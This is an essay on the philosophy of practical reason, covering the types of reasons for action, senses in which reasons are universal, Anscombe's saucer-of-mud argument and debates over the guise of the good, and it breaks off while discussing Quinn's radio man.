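# Universal and idiosyncratic reasons for action

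## What a reason is, and four things "universal" can mean

A reason for action is a consideration that bears on what someone does or ought to do. People cite reasons to explain what someone did ("she left early because the last train goes at eleven") and to defend or criticise it ("you had no reason to shout at him"). Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers have argued about how these two uses are related, often testing their answers on odd or private desires. When a man acts on a wish that hardly anyone shares, some philosophers hold that we understand him only once we find something in his action that anyone could recognise as a reason. Others think it can be enough to say that he wanted to.

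### Galahad and the flag

James Lenman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action: Justification vs. Explanation* (2009), imagines a man called Galahad who is sticking pins in a Paraguayan flag. Galahad hates Paraguayans, thinks them evil and wants to destroy them. An acquaintance who hoped to make this hatred harmless has persuaded him that the most efficient way to destroy Paraguayans is to stick pins in their flag. So we know why he is doing it, and in some detail. Yet nothing speaks for what he does. His belief is false and his aim is indefensible. (One might quibble that the pins at least keep him away from real weapons. That was the acquaintance's reason for the trick, though, and it plays no part in Galahad's thinking.)

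Lenman uses the case to separate reasons that explain from reasons that justify. Other philosophers draw finer distinctions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action: Justification, Motivation, Explanation* (2016, revised 2024), Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way show why with the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has convinced him that she is unfaithful. Nothing favours the killing. Othello acts on her supposed infidelity, which he broods over when he considers what to do. But Desdemona was faithful, and an infidelity that never took place can hardly explain her death. Othello did believe that she was unfaithful, and that belief explains why he killed her.

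This gives three notions of a reason. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is a consideration the agent acted on, whether or not it really favours the act. An explanatory reason is a fact that explains the act. Galahad has no normative reason to stick pins in the flag. His motivating reason is that the pins will destroy Paraguayans, and the explanatory reason is that he believes this and wants them destroyed. Some philosophers refuse to call a falsehood a reason and would say that Galahad acted on an apparent reason, but this disagreement is partly about labels.

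Often a single consideration fills all these roles. If a finance minister taxes sugary drinks because the tax will reduce obesity in children, that fact favours the tax, motivates her and helps to explain what she does. But a consideration can fill only some of the roles when the agent is mistaken or has other aims. Lenman's second character, Lancelot, campaigns for the rainforest only because he wants to impress Guinevere. She is not impressed by such things, and marriage to her would make him miserable, so the considerations that move him do not support what he does. The campaign may still be worth supporting, in which case there are good normative reasons for what he does, but they do not help to explain why he does it.

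A normative reason can be outweighed. In Lenman's example, if a cigarette would give pleasure, that is a real reason to smoke it, even for someone who rightly concludes that the reasons against are stronger. Philosophers call such a reason pro tanto, meaning that it counts for something "to that extent". People can also be wrong about their own motivating reasons. Sylvan and Chang, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Practical Reason*, describe someone who congratulates an old enemy on a prize and says that it was the decent thing to do, until a therapist suggests that the real motive was a wish to be liked. Some explanations of an action don't mention any reason of the agent's at all. I may snap at you because I slept badly, even though I didn't consider my bad sleep a reason to snap.

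### Belief and desire

Galahad's story has two working parts, a want and a belief about how to satisfy it. Donald Davidson argued that every explanation of an action by the agent's reasons has both. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a paper of 1963 that opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he proposes that whoever acts for a reason

(a) has some pro attitude towards actions of a certain kind, and
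(b) believes that this action is of that kind.

He calls the pair the agent's primary reason. "Pro attitude" is a deliberately broad term. It covers desires, urges, moral views, aesthetic principles, social conventions and lifelong traits, as well as passing fancies such as a sudden wish to touch a woman's elbow.

In Davidson's example, a man comes home and flips a switch. He has a pro attitude towards turning on the light, and he believes that flipping the switch will turn it on. Together, the attitude and the belief explain why he flipped it. He also unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. On Davidson's view, the man did one thing, which can be described in several ways, and a primary reason can explain it under one description but not another. Wanting light explains why the man flipped the switch, but it doesn't explain alerting the prowler as something he did for a reason.

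A matching pair does not yet explain an action, because people can have a reason to do something and do it for a different reason. Alvarez and Way give the example of someone who vacuums early in the morning. She will have no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She may see both as reasons to vacuum then but act on only one of them. According to Davidson, the one she acted on, her primary reason, must have caused the action, and the "because" in "she did it because" is the ordinary "because" of cause and effect.

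Davidson says that whenever the pair is in place, there is something to be said for the action from the agent's point of view, though he calls the sense in which this justifies the action "somewhat anaemic". Even Galahad's pins pass this test. The idea that every action has something to be said for it in the agent's eyes is close to an old thesis, the guise of the good, which holds that whatever we desire or intentionally do appears good to us in some respect. Davidson's formula is weaker, since it requires only a pro attitude of some kind.

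Davidson's primary reasons are states of mind, and for decades philosophers took motivating reasons to be states of mind too. According to Alvarez and Way's encyclopedia entry, that is now a minority view. Othello, for example, ponders what he thinks Desdemona has done and gives no thought to his own beliefs. Jonathan Dancy adds that it must be possible to act for a good reason, so a motivating reason must be something that could favour the act, and it is the rain that favours taking an umbrella, not my belief that it is raining. Davidson's primary reasons are better treated as explanatory reasons, as Alvarez proposes in an earlier version of the entry. They explain why the man flipped the switch, but the reason he acted on was that flipping it would give him light.

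### Four claims about universality

Philosophers have meant at least four things by "reasons are universal", and an example about coffee can show how they differ. Suppose that Ines enjoys the bitterness of black coffee and has a cup in front of her, and that her brother can't stand black coffee.

**Universal in form.** On this reading, a reason for one person is a reason for anyone in relevantly the same situation, and the situation may include the person's tastes. Thomas Nagel gave the claim a precise shape in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), which Michael Ridge quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action: Agent-Neutral vs. Agent-Relative*. To each reason there corresponds a predicate R, a description that events may or may not satisfy, such that:

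For every person p and every event A: if R(A), then p has a prima facie reason to promote A.

"Prima facie" here means that other reasons may outweigh this one, and performing an action counts as a simple way of promoting it. For Ines, let A be drinking the coffee and let R be "will give p a taste that p enjoys". By the formula, Ines then has a reason to drink the coffee, and so does everyone else who enjoys the taste. Her brother has no such reason because he doesn't enjoy it. This is consistent, since the two differ in the one respect that R mentions.

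Particularists such as Dancy reject even this seemingly weak claim, because they hold that a consideration can be a reason in one setting and no reason in another. The fact that a phone call would please my friend is usually a reason to make it, but it may not be if the pleasure would be a sadistic one, taken in some misfortune of mine. Defenders of the formula reply that we described the reason carelessly and that the real reason was the prospect of innocent pleasure. They can probably always revise the reason in this way, but the more of the situation they include in R, the less the formula rules out.

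**Desire-independent.** A reason is universal in this stronger sense if the agent has it whatever he or she wants. Ines's reason does not seem to be like that, because she would lose it if she stopped liking the taste, even if the coffee stayed the same. In Sylvan and Chang's example, a dentist tells you that the tissue in a tooth is inflamed. The inflammation counts in favour of an operation, and most people would say that it does so however little you want to go. Subjectivists about reasons disagree. Wiland (2015) sums up their position in *Reasons for action*: you have reason to do only what you want. For them, the inflammation gives you a reason only if it connects with some desire of yours, perhaps the desire not to be in pain next week.

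An opponent of subjectivism can dispute even the coffee example by saying that enjoying a taste is different from wanting it, and that everybody has reason to seek enjoyment whether they want it or not. On that view, Ines's particular reason still varies with her palate, but the principle behind it does not vary with anyone's desires. "Desire-independent" can therefore describe either the particular reason or the principle behind it, and an argument can easily seem to succeed only because it switches between the two.

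"Universal" can mean **agent-neutral**, so that a reason for one person to promote something is a reason for everyone to promote that same thing. The test, using Nagel's formula, is whether R contains the variable p, which stands for the person who has the reason. Ridge applies it to a phone call that would make a friend happy. If the reason to call is that it "will make someone happy", R does not contain p and the reason is agent-neutral, since a stranger's happiness would have done as well. If the reason is that the call "will make p's friend happy", R contains p and the reason is agent-relative. Ines's R contains p twice, so her reason is a reason for her to drink her coffee but not for her brother to see that she gets it.

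He may still have a reason under a different principle, that everyone has reason to promote anyone's enjoyment, including hers. In 1970 Nagel argued that an agent-neutral reason corresponds to every agent-relative one. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986) he still thought so about pleasure and pain, but no longer about personal projects. Someone who longs to climb Kilimanjaro may have a good reason to climb it even if no one else has a reason to help. In *The Reasons We Can Share*, Korsgaard (1993) describes such agent-relative reasons as universal in one sense, because they are alike for everyone, but also as "personal property".

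The agent-neutral sense is stronger than the desire-independent one. If R mentions p's desires, it mentions p, so a reason that depends in this way on what the agent wants cannot be agent-neutral. But a reason can be desire-independent without being agent-neutral. Egoists say that each person has reason to do only what is good for that person. On their view, these reasons can hold whatever the person wants, but they are all agent-relative.

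**Intelligible to anyone.** The last claim is that other people can understand what the agent sees in the thing, whether or not they have any reason to pursue it themselves. Ines's reason clearly meets this standard. Her brother shudders at coffee, but he enjoys other flavours, so he knows what sort of thing she is telling him when she says she loves the bitterness.

Korsgaard thinks that most personal ambitions are like this. A mountaineer who is asked why she climbs may mention the wide views, the struggle with the elements or the overcoming of fear. She can communicate these reasons to others, and Korsgaard concludes that others can at least potentially share them. Korsgaard also argues that other people's ends give us reasons, so that someone nearby who needs help with an ambition has a claim on us. This is a much stronger claim, since I can understand why a man collects barbed wire and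 still wonder why I should drive him to the auction. To support it, Korsgaard relies on a further premise, that we owe respect to the humanity of the person who has the end. A critic can accept everything she says about intelligibility and still reject that premise.

So Ines's reason is universal in form and intelligible to anyone, but it is not agent-neutral, or desire-independent if her liking counts as a desire. Two philosophers may both be describing it correctly when one says that all reasons are universal and the other says that reasons depend on individual taste.

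### Unusual tastes and brute desires

The word "idiosyncratic" can describe either an unusual taste or a brute desire. An unusual taste is a desire that few people share but whose appeal the person can explain. Someone who salts her coffee, for example, can tell us that the salt softens the bitterness and that she enjoys the result. A desire is brute when the person can say nothing about its object that anyone would recognise as favouring it. Lenman reports an example from Derek Parfit, a critic of subjectivism, of a person whose strange motives include a wish to eat light bulbs. If we add that she expects no pleasure from it, is not curious about the crunch, has no bet to win, is making no protest and can say nothing else for it, her desire is brute.

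The difference between them doesn't depend on how rare the desire is. An urge to avoid the cracks in the pavement is common, but it can still be brute if the walker doesn't find avoiding them amusing, lucky or soothing. The origin of the desire doesn't matter much either. Korsgaard borrows Nagel's distinction between motivated desires, which we can give reasons for, and unmotivated ones, which are simply caused in us. Hunger is unmotivated, yet a hungry man can give plenty of reasons for eating.

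It is hard in practice to tell when a desire is brute. Korsgaard remarks that the person who answers "I just want to" "isn't offering you his reason" and is fending off incomprehension, perhaps because he feels inarticulate or because his listener is being slow. His failure to explain the desire is therefore weak evidence that it is brute. The eater of light bulbs is a clear case only if we stipulate that there is nothing he could say to explain his desire, and one may reasonably doubt how often this is true of real people.

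The formal claim about universality does not exclude brute desires as sources of reasons. If the wish to eat light bulbs gives this woman a reason, it gives one to anybody with the same wish, which satisfies Nagel's formula. Of the four claims, only the one about intelligibility distinguishes her from the woman with the salt.

### Explaining and justifying

Whether an idiosyncratic desire can explain an action is easily confused with whether it can justify the action, in the sense of providing a normative reason for it, even a weak one.

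Answering "yes" to the question about explanation leaves the question about justification open, as Galahad and the eater of light bulbs both show. Davidson's schema fits the eater because she has a pro attitude towards eating light bulbs and believes that this is a light bulb. Parfit and a subjectivist can both accept this causal explanation of why she bites and still disagree about what favours her action. A subjectivist who counts every actual desire will say that she has some reason to bite, though no doubt one outweighed by the reasons against. Parfit takes that consequence to be an objection to subjectivism.

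Someone else may say that her desire does not even explain the biting, because "she wanted to" only reports that the biting was intentional and leaves us as puzzled as before. When asked why they did something, people sometimes answer "for no reason", which Davidson takes to mean that they had no reason beyond wanting to do it. Whether that desire gives a thin explanation or none depends on what it takes to understand an agent, and we could settle this without deciding what anyone ought to do.

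The independence holds in the other direction too. Suppose Ines's brother, years later, has come to like bitter things without noticing, and he accepts a cup of coffee purely out of politeness to his host. The enjoyment he is about to have is a reason in favour of drinking the coffee, but it does not explain why he drinks it.

Sylvan and Chang warn against confusing two debates that both go under David Hume's name. One is about whether only desires can ultimately move us to act, and the other is about whether our desires are the source of our normative reasons. A person can consistently accept the Humean answer about motivation and reject the one about normative reasons. William Frankena came close to this in 1958. According to Lenman, he conceded that the reasons that move people depend on their motives, but denied that the reasons that justify their actions do. Inferring one Humean answer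 from the other requires a further premise that links them, such as Bernard Williams's claim that nothing can be a reason for a person unless they could come to act on it by sound deliberation from their existing motives.

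## A saucer of mud and a can of paint: must every desire aim at some good?

The woman who wants to eat light bulbs has nothing to say in favour of eating them. Some philosophers doubt that her story makes sense, because they think nobody can want a thing without seeing some good in it. On their view, if she sees nothing good in eating light bulbs, she can't want to eat them. The best-known modern argument for this view is in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), and its main example is a saucer of mud.

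### "I just want it"

Anscombe suggests that anyone who thinks people can want just anything should try telling someone that he wants a saucer of mud or a mountain ash twig. The other person will probably ask what for, and he should reply that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. Yao (2019), in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*, describes two ways the conversation could continue. The listener can look for something the man might see in the mud or the twig. Perhaps he is playing at being a witch, or wants a rustic centrepiece for the dining table. If nothing turns up, the listener will have to conclude that the man is, in Anscombe's phrase, "a babbling loon". In her view, the listener can't accept "I just want it" as a complete answer, because it makes the word "want" senseless. If the man insists on having the mud, "we want to know what the having amounts to".

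The example rests on the claim that questions about why someone wants a thing stop at what Anscombe calls a desirability characterisation, a description that shows what the agent sees as good in the thing wanted. Gosling, in *Desirability Characterisations*, explains this with a farmer going to market to buy a Jersey cow. Asked what he wants the cow for, the farmer answers, "Any farm like mine could do with a Jersey cow." A townsman may not know why a farm could do with one, but it would be absurd for him to ask what the farmer wants with something he could do with.

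In steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. When someone acts for a reason, there is something he wants, and we can ask what he wants it for.
2. If he names some further thing, we can ask the same question about that.
3. The questions stop only when he describes what he wants as desirable in some way, for instance as pleasant or healthy.
4. "I just want it" does not describe the thing in any way. It repeats that he wants it and leaves us asking what he would gain by having it.

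So a man who can say nothing else about his mud has not yet told us of anything he wants.

Anscombe doesn't apply this to everything people do. She allows that someone may doodle for no particular reason, or stand on tiptoe to see whether he can reach a spot on the wall. But she imagines a man who hunts out all the green books in his house, spreads them carefully on the roof and says he has no particular reason. She thinks we cannot understand him unless he is joking.

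Seeing some good in a thing is also not enough for wanting it in the sense that leads to action. A diner may agree that lobster is tasty but leave it alone because it disagrees with him. The argument doesn't assume that everyone is after the same good, either. As Gosling points out, the answers "it is pleasant" and "it is healthy" don't reduce to each other. "It is a good thing to have" implies that there is an answer of this kind without giving it, because a thing can be good to have only by being pleasant, healthy, or good in some other particular way.

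### Mistakes about the thing and mistakes about the good

Anscombe does not deny that people often want things that turn out to be no good. Bond (1981), in *On Desiring the Desirable*, cites her claim that a man must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". In her view, he may be wrong to see it that way, but the good he has in mind "must really be one of the many forms of good".

Suppose a man buys an expensive copper bracelet because he thinks it will cure his arthritis, and it does nothing for his joints. He is wrong about what the bracelet does, but his desire still aims at a real good, relief from pain. Now suppose another man wants the bracelet because it weighs a prime number of grams, which he regards as good in itself. He may be right about the weight, but he is mistaken about what is good, and Anscombe thinks a mistake of that sort leaves us with nothing we can understand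 as a desire.

On Anscombe's account, standards that other people share become part of the agent's own point of view. On Davidson's, something can be said for any action from the agent's point of view, but only relative to attitudes the agent happens to have. Anscombe's agent, by contrast, can't make a thing count as good simply by regarding it as good. When the arthritic man tells himself what he sees in the bracelet, he draws on goods that the rest of us recognise too. Talbot Brewer, whom Yao quotes, says that to see someone as an agent at all we must assume "a partial community of shared or at least mutually intelligible values".

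This community of values is thin, since Anscombe requires only that anyone could understand what the arthritic man sees in the bracelet. He has no good reason to buy a bracelet that doesn't work, and his neighbours may have no reason to help him pay for it.

It is not clear how strict Anscombe means to be. According to Yao, she holds that we can understand even a Nazi officer bent on genocide. Yao explains that a human being could plausibly, though mistakenly, believe that genocide is good. This test is looser than the one Bond quotes, because the officer is mistaken about value itself. Under the stricter test, we would have to find some real good, such as loyalty, that the officer wrongly thinks his crimes serve. With a little ingenuity we can nearly always find one, so the strict test may not exclude much.

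### Strange wants and familiar ones

Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, thinks that much of the mud example's force comes from grammar. When people say what they want, they usually just name a thing, and their listeners work out the rest from what human beings normally do with such things. In a restaurant, "I want a fish" means that I want to eat one. On a riverbank, with a rod in my hand, it means that I want to catch one. Nobody has a standard use for saucers of mud, so the listener can only guess. If I say instead that I want someone to bring me a saucer of mud and put it in my hands, the listener knows exactly what I want, and may for that reason decide that I'm weird.

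Lenman points out that calling a desire "unintelligible" can mean two things. We may not see why anybody would want the thing, such as the most uncomfortable seat on the plane, or we may not be able to tell what the person is supposed to want at all. Anscombe seems to mean the second, since she talks of nonsense, but only the first applies to a man who has spelled out his desire for mud. Lenman seems to be right about this, so Anscombe's argument would fail if it were only about the meaning of the word "want".

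Yao instead defends a claim about people, that a desire is intelligible when it leaves room for our ordinary reactions to the person who has it. Suppose a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder washes her hands seven times before she leaves home. We can state precisely what she is driven to do and still not see it as something she wants in the way she might want a holiday. Yao explains what is missing by using P. F. Strawson's contrast between two stances we can take towards a person. We can see the person as a fellow agent and feel reactions such as resentment, indignation and admiration, or we can stand back and treat the person as someone to manage, cure or study. We condemn a man who wants to do something cruel, but if he covers his roof with green books and sees no point in it, we don't know what to condemn or admire, and we tend to stand back.

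The hand-washer's loss of self-control doesn't fully explain why she puzzles us. Yao points out that the man with the green books may work with great care and be able to stop whenever he likes, yet he still baffles us. An artist who can't stop to eat or sleep until she has finished a picture has much less control than he does, but we understand her well enough.

Ordinary habits raise a different difficulty. Gosling describes a man on holiday who searches a small town for a restaurant because he wants breakfast. If pressed, he may agree that breakfast is enjoyable or keeps one going through the morning, but he had never thought about it. To him, breakfast is just what one has. Still, he reasoned from wanting breakfast to looking for a restaurant, so he isn't like the doodler, who has no particular reason. Anscombe could count "it's breakfast" as a desirability characterisation, but then she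 could hardly refuse to count lunch and tea. Or she could say that his reasoning is defective, which seems harsh when he wants something so ordinary.

The breakfast case suggests that familiarity can stop our questions just as well as goodness can. Lenman takes a similar view of desirability characteristics. He grants that they are real and that we usually want things because of them, but suspects that they grow out of our settled habits of wanting and liking. Anscombe holds the reverse, and explicitly denies that the trouble with the mud is only that people don't usually want it. The example doesn't settle the disagreement, because wanting mud is unusual and it is also hard to see any good in it.

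### A lifelong yen

Davidson has an example that seems to flatly contradict Anscombe's. To show how little a pro attitude involves, he remarks that a man may have a yen all his life to drink a can of paint, and may finally drink it because he wants to, without ever believing that it would be worth doing, even at the moment he yields.

But a person can see something in an action without thinking it worth doing. The paint drinker might love the paint's gloss and thickness and wonder how it would feel to swallow it, while being sure that he ought to leave it alone. If so, he can offer a desirability characterisation, which is enough for Anscombe. The case counts against her view only if we add that nothing about the paint attracts him, and Davidson does not add this. On the previous page he says that we can't explain an action just by reporting that it appealed to the agent; we must indicate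 "what it was about the action that appealed". A few pages later he adopts Anscombe's idea and says that, given the agent's belief and attitude, we can always construct an argument that the action has some "desirability characteristic".

Davidson and Anscombe differ over what the man can say appealed to him about drinking the paint. Davidson's schema requires a pro attitude towards a kind of action, and drinking paint is a kind of action. So under the schema, the man can say that drinking the paint appealed to him because it was a case of drinking paint. Anscombe would say this only repeats "I just want it."

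In a 1987 paper, Michael Smith suggested that if we know the paint drinker has always had a yen to drink paint, we can see a "partial justification" for his doing so, in the thin sense that a state of his own moved him to it. Yao replies that anyone baffled by his drinking paint will be just as baffled to learn that he has wanted to for years. It doesn't help if he also approves of this desire and hopes it will move him to act, because then we have two strange things to understand. She says much the same about Thomas Nagel's case of a man who wants a drink from a nearby vending machine but puts his coin in a pencil sharpener. Learning that he was conditioned to do this tells us the cause, but it may make him look even more like a mechanism.

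A lifelong yen seems able to explain why the man drank the paint, and might even let us predict when he will do it again, without showing what he saw in it. Yao herself accepts that states of mind other than intelligible desires can move people and explain what they do. To that extent, we can accept both Davidson's causal account and Anscombe's demand, since they address different questions about the same act.

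In later essays Davidson moved closer to the guise of the good. In one he wrote that the thesis has "an air of self-evidence". In another he considered a cook who adds sage to a stew because he wants to improve the taste, and argued that the natural expression of this desire is the evaluative sentence "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew."

### Judging, appearing and taking as good

Davidson's sentence about the stew could mean several things. In *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, Orsi distinguishes three versions of the thesis. The strongest is the judgement view, on which wanting a thing involves judging that it is good, or good for oneself. It has few defenders today, partly because, as the paint drinker shows, a man can yield to a temptation without thinking well of what tempts him.

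On the appearance view, the thing desired need only seem good, somewhat as a stick half in water seems bent to a person who knows that it is straight. A dieter can see the cake as good while judging that it isn't. Defenders of the attitude view go further and hold that the person need not think about goodness at all. When I believe that it is raining, I take this to be true, but I am thinking about the rain and not about truth. They say that desire is likewise a way of taking something as good, so the cook can think only about his stew.

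Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, observes that a young child wants things long before it has any concept of their being worth wanting. He doubts that anyone could teach a child that concept except by disciplining desires the child already has. This is a serious objection to the judgement view. It also threatens the appearance view, unless a thing can seem good to a creature without a concept of goodness. It does not apply to the attitude view, which Velleman regards as an improvement, so he needs a different argument against that view.

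### Satan and the broken crockery

His argument begins from the desire to do something bad because it is bad. Michael Stocker had argued from such cases in "Desiring the Bad" (1979). Yao describes a person in a foul or desperate mood who may want to destroy something precious and may aim at whatever strikes him as a bad thing to do. Stocker called the view that we desire only the apparent good "clearly and simply false". Its defenders reply that such a person must see some good in the destruction, perhaps the exercise of his own power.

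Velleman thinks that this reply spoils the cases. His example is Milton's Satan, who responds to his defeat by saying "Evil be thou my Good". Anscombe suggests that if we asked this Satan what is good about evil's being bad, he might answer that good is slavish and inglorious, and that by choosing evil he keeps his liberty intact. Velleman calls this "a rather sappy Satan", because he loves liberty and glory and rejects the good only after finding fault with it. Velleman thinks a properly satanic Satan would desire what he correctly believes to be unworthy of desire.

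This rests on a theory of how desire differs from belief. Velleman borrows Anscombe's comparison of belief to an inventory and desire to a shopping list. An inventory represents goods as already on the shelves, while a shopping list represents them as things to get. Similarly, to believe something is to regard it as true, and to want something is to regard it as something to be made true. Velleman doesn't object to saying that we regard what we want as good, if that just means regarding it as something to be made true. He objects when philosophers treat this attitude as an opinion about what is worth getting.

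According to Velleman, people who believe something, fantasise about it or assume it for the sake of argument all regard it as true, but only the believer tries to get the truth right. That is why nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", though anyone can assume it to see what would follow. If desire aimed in the same way at getting the good right, nobody could desire a thing as bad. Velleman thinks that people plainly do, so he concludes that desire aims only at what is attainable. We can't want the impossible in the sense in which we want a cup of tea, though we can wish for it. So a desire by itself no more shows that an action is justified than a fantasy does.

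Much of this depends on how the perverse cases are described, and Satan is not an ideal example for Velleman. In Milton's poem he immediately adds that through evil he will share an empire with the King of Heaven, which is the sort of answer Anscombe would expect. Velleman's other example is stronger. After a terrible disappointment, a man sinks into despair, stays at home with the shades drawn and smashes some crockery. He isn't doing it to feel better, since trying to feel better seems to him as ludicrous as everything else. If smashing plates struck him as a good thing to do, or even as good for someone in despair, he would deliberately avoid it. He smashes them because doing so seems utterly worthless. Velleman holds that he is nevertheless acting for a reason, because given his despair it makes sense to do what is worthless.

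A defender of the guise of the good might say that the man sees smashing the plates as fitting or honest, and so as good in a way. Velleman can answer the judgement view by saying that a man who judged the act good in any way would stop. Velleman has more trouble ruling out that the act appears good to the man in some way the man would never admit. But if the man would deny these appearances and they make no difference to what he does, the defender will find it hard to say what evidence could count against the thesis.

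But almost everyone can understand the despairing man. People who have been very unhappy know the mood, and most others can imagine it. He is unlike the man who wants a saucer of mud and can say nothing about it. So if Velleman is right, we can understand some desires without finding any good in them, but we may still need to find something in them that we recognise.

Velleman also allows that merely having a desire may give a person a reason to act, even when the person is unaware of the desire. But he denies that simply having the desire puts the person in touch with that reason. A subjectivist about normative reasons could accept everything he says about Satan and the plates.

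### Williams's extra step

Satan and the man in despair are unusual agents, but Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), uses ordinary wants to object to the guise of the good. He was attacking a Kantian argument that tries to derive morality from the bare fact that we are agents. On this argument, anyone who wants various outcomes must think them good, and must therefore think his own freedom good, since he needs it to secure them. This seems to lead easily to valuing other people's freedom as well. Williams rejects the first inference, because he thinks that going from wanting a thing to thinking it good takes "an extra step".

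Orsi finds three arguments in the passage, though he doesn't insist that Williams meant them to be separate. One concerns personal ends. To call a thing good is to suppose, however hazily, that other people could acknowledge it as good too, but a football supporter who wants his team to win may not suppose this. A second, the argument from immediate ends, applies if we reply that he must at least think the win would be good for him. What is good for him is a matter of his longer-term interests, and people often want things without thinking about those.

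The remaining argument concerns someone who puts all the value in her life into a single desire, which in Orsi's example is the desire to live a spiritual and celibate life. Such a person may still desire sex. But if every desire involved valuing its object, she would be putting some value into sex, and so not all of it into the one desire. To put all value into one desire, she would have to have no other desires, which is absurd.

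Defenders of the appearance view can reply that she judges only the spiritual life to be worth living, and that sex merely appears good to her. Orsi answers that an appearance of value is still a kind of evaluation, so her values would conflict, when only her motives are supposed to. But perhaps sex can appear good to her without her valuing it at all, just as a stick I know to be straight can look bent without my believing even slightly that it is. Orsi's argument seems much stronger against the judgement view, which few people hold. He claims only that it leaves the burden of proof with defenders of the thesis.

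Defenders might also say that the supporter sees the win as good in a way that belongs to him alone, or as good only here and now. Orsi suspects that philosophers would be inventing these goods to save the theory. Defenders might instead say that the supporter sees the win as valuable simply in that he finds it valuable. But if we ask him what is good about the win and he replies that he finds it good, we will still want to know what he finds good about it, which leaves him in the same position as the man with the mud.

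Some philosophers have therefore replaced goodness with normative reasons. On their proposal, to want something is to see some consideration as counting in its favour, which may not require any thought about value. Orsi doubts even this. If I think I have a reason to win a tennis match, I expect my opponent to acknowledge that I have it, and I am committed to thinking that anyone in exactly my circumstances would have one too. That is more than Williams would allow in a bare want, but only slightly more. The formal claim about universality, as Nagel's formula showed, is compatible with the wish to eat light bulbs, so the football supporter could accept it while giving up almost nothing. Orsi grants that his case against this proposal is not conclusive.

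He ends by suggesting that the thesis might hold for an agent's desires as a whole without holding for each of them. A woman whose life is full of things she values could then have a stray desire in which she sees nothing, and we would still understand her as an agent. This fits Lenman's view that our talk of reasons comes from large, stable patterns of desire, and that we learn little about them from one disconnected desire, however weird. Both suggestions leave room for a brute desire in an otherwise ordinary life, but they do so by giving up the claim that makes the mud example so striking, which was about every desire that moves us to act for a reason.

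### Does "good" exclude anything?

Some defenders of the guise of the good reply to all these examples at once. According to Yao, they regard the thesis as purely formal. It describes the structure of human action, in which the agent sets an end and represents it as worth pursuing, but it does not specify which ends people can set. Matthew Boyle and Douglas Lavin say their own version concerns the form of the concept "good", not its content. On this view, Stocker's cases are irrelevant, because the destructive man represents whatever he wants as good in the formal sense by making it his end.

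Yao tests this reply on the case that first made the thesis attractive. If we learn that the man who wants a saucer of mud regards having one as good in itself, we understand him no better. If he instead wants a twig so that he can lean it against his house, and regards leaning it there as a final good, we are puzzled about why he regards that as good. The formal thesis allows both desires, because it allows any desire whose owner regards its object as good.

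The formal thesis still separates what people do from what merely happens to them, since a man who sneezes or slips on ice has set no end. But it can't separate wanting mud from wanting tea. Its defender therefore has to choose what "good" means. If it can mean anything the agent treats as an end, Satan and the broken crockery are not counterexamples, but the thesis also allows the man's desire for mud. If it means one of the goods that human beings can recognise, as Anscombe said, the thesis excludes that desire, but the perverse cases count against it again.

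Yao accepts that there is a limit on what people can intelligibly desire but drops the claim that goodness sets it. She argues that the limit depends on whether the thing has some quality that human beings find naturally attractive. If a woman says she wants something "Because it's so shiny!" or "Because it's so huge!", we understand her at once, even if neither she nor we think there is anything good about being shiny or huge. She doesn't have to believe that human beings find the quality naturally attractive either, as long as she is drawn to it herself.

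An objector may say that a taste for shiny things is a crude appetite, like a taste for sugar, and that the guise of the good was never meant to cover such appetites. Yao answers with the example of charm in conversation. It takes perception and experience to tell real charm from flattery or mere good looks, and people get better at it. So the attraction is intelligent and can be mistaken. The mistake is that the person isn't charming after all, and Yao sees no need to add that charm must be good. Someone could insist that whatever attracts us thereby seems good to us. In Plato's *Symposium*, Diotima teaches that love of beautiful bodies leads, with education, to love of the Good itself. But that is a large theory about human attraction, and a defender who relies on it can no longer present the guise of the good as a merely formal thesis.

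Yao coins the word "adesirable" for things that are not attractive to human beings in any way. Her examples include drinking cans of paint, counting blades of grass without end and rubbing one's face along the north-east sides of buildings. Being adesirable doesn't imply being bad, or vice versa. We understand cruelty and hate it, but we find nothing to hate in a man who wants only to count grass. Yao finds the distinction in Aristotle, who described certain "beastly" states as "less grave than vice, but more frightening". His examples of beastliness range from ripping a child from the womb to plucking out hairs and eating dirt.

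The middle position handles the cases better than its rivals do. It explains why Satan and the man in despair are intelligible even if they see no good in what they do, provided that destruction and defiance can attract people, and it still counts the desire for a saucer of mud as unintelligible. Its weak point is that it depends on what people find attractive, and Yao says she has no theory of attractiveness. Without one, it is easy to mistake the limits of our own experience for the limits of human nature, as Aristotle's dirt-eaters show. People in many parts of the world eat clay, and some say that they like the taste or that it settles the stomach. These explanations make the desire intelligible, so what looked like a brute desire was an unusual taste that Aristotle didn't share.

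A desire can also be fully intelligible by Yao's standard even when there is no reason to satisfy it. If a guest pockets a teaspoon because it is so shiny, we can understand what drew him to it, but the shine may not have given him even a slight reason to take it.

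## The man who turns on every radio: is an urge a reason?

Warren Quinn imagined a man who, unlike the guest who pockets the shiny teaspoon, finds nothing attractive in what he does. Whenever he sees that a radio near him is off, he tries to turn it on, other things being equal. He doesn't do it to hear music, news or anything else, and he has no further purpose. Quinn tells the story in the first person and calls the man's condition a "strange functional state", meaning a state that we identify by its causes and effects. It consists only of a disposition to turn on radios. Later writers often say that the man has an urge, but we usually feel our urges, and Quinn does not mention a feeling.

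The case comes from *Putting Rationality in Its Place*, an essay in Quinn's collection *Morality and Action* (1993). The essay begins with an old dispute over whether moral thought consists of beliefs, which can be true, or of attitudes such as desires and preferences, which can't. Quinn uses the radio man to ask whether a desire or similar attitude could give anyone a reason if it is only a disposition to act.

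### From a disposition to a reason

He thinks that the state gives the man no reason to turn on radios, not even a weak one, and not even when turning them on would cost nothing. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, agree with him but point out that he doesn't argue for this verdict. His remarks suggest an argument along these lines:

1. Suppose that wanting something is just being in a state that disposes you to bring it about.
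2. Such a state points you in a certain direction, but it need not involve any thought that there is something good in going that way.
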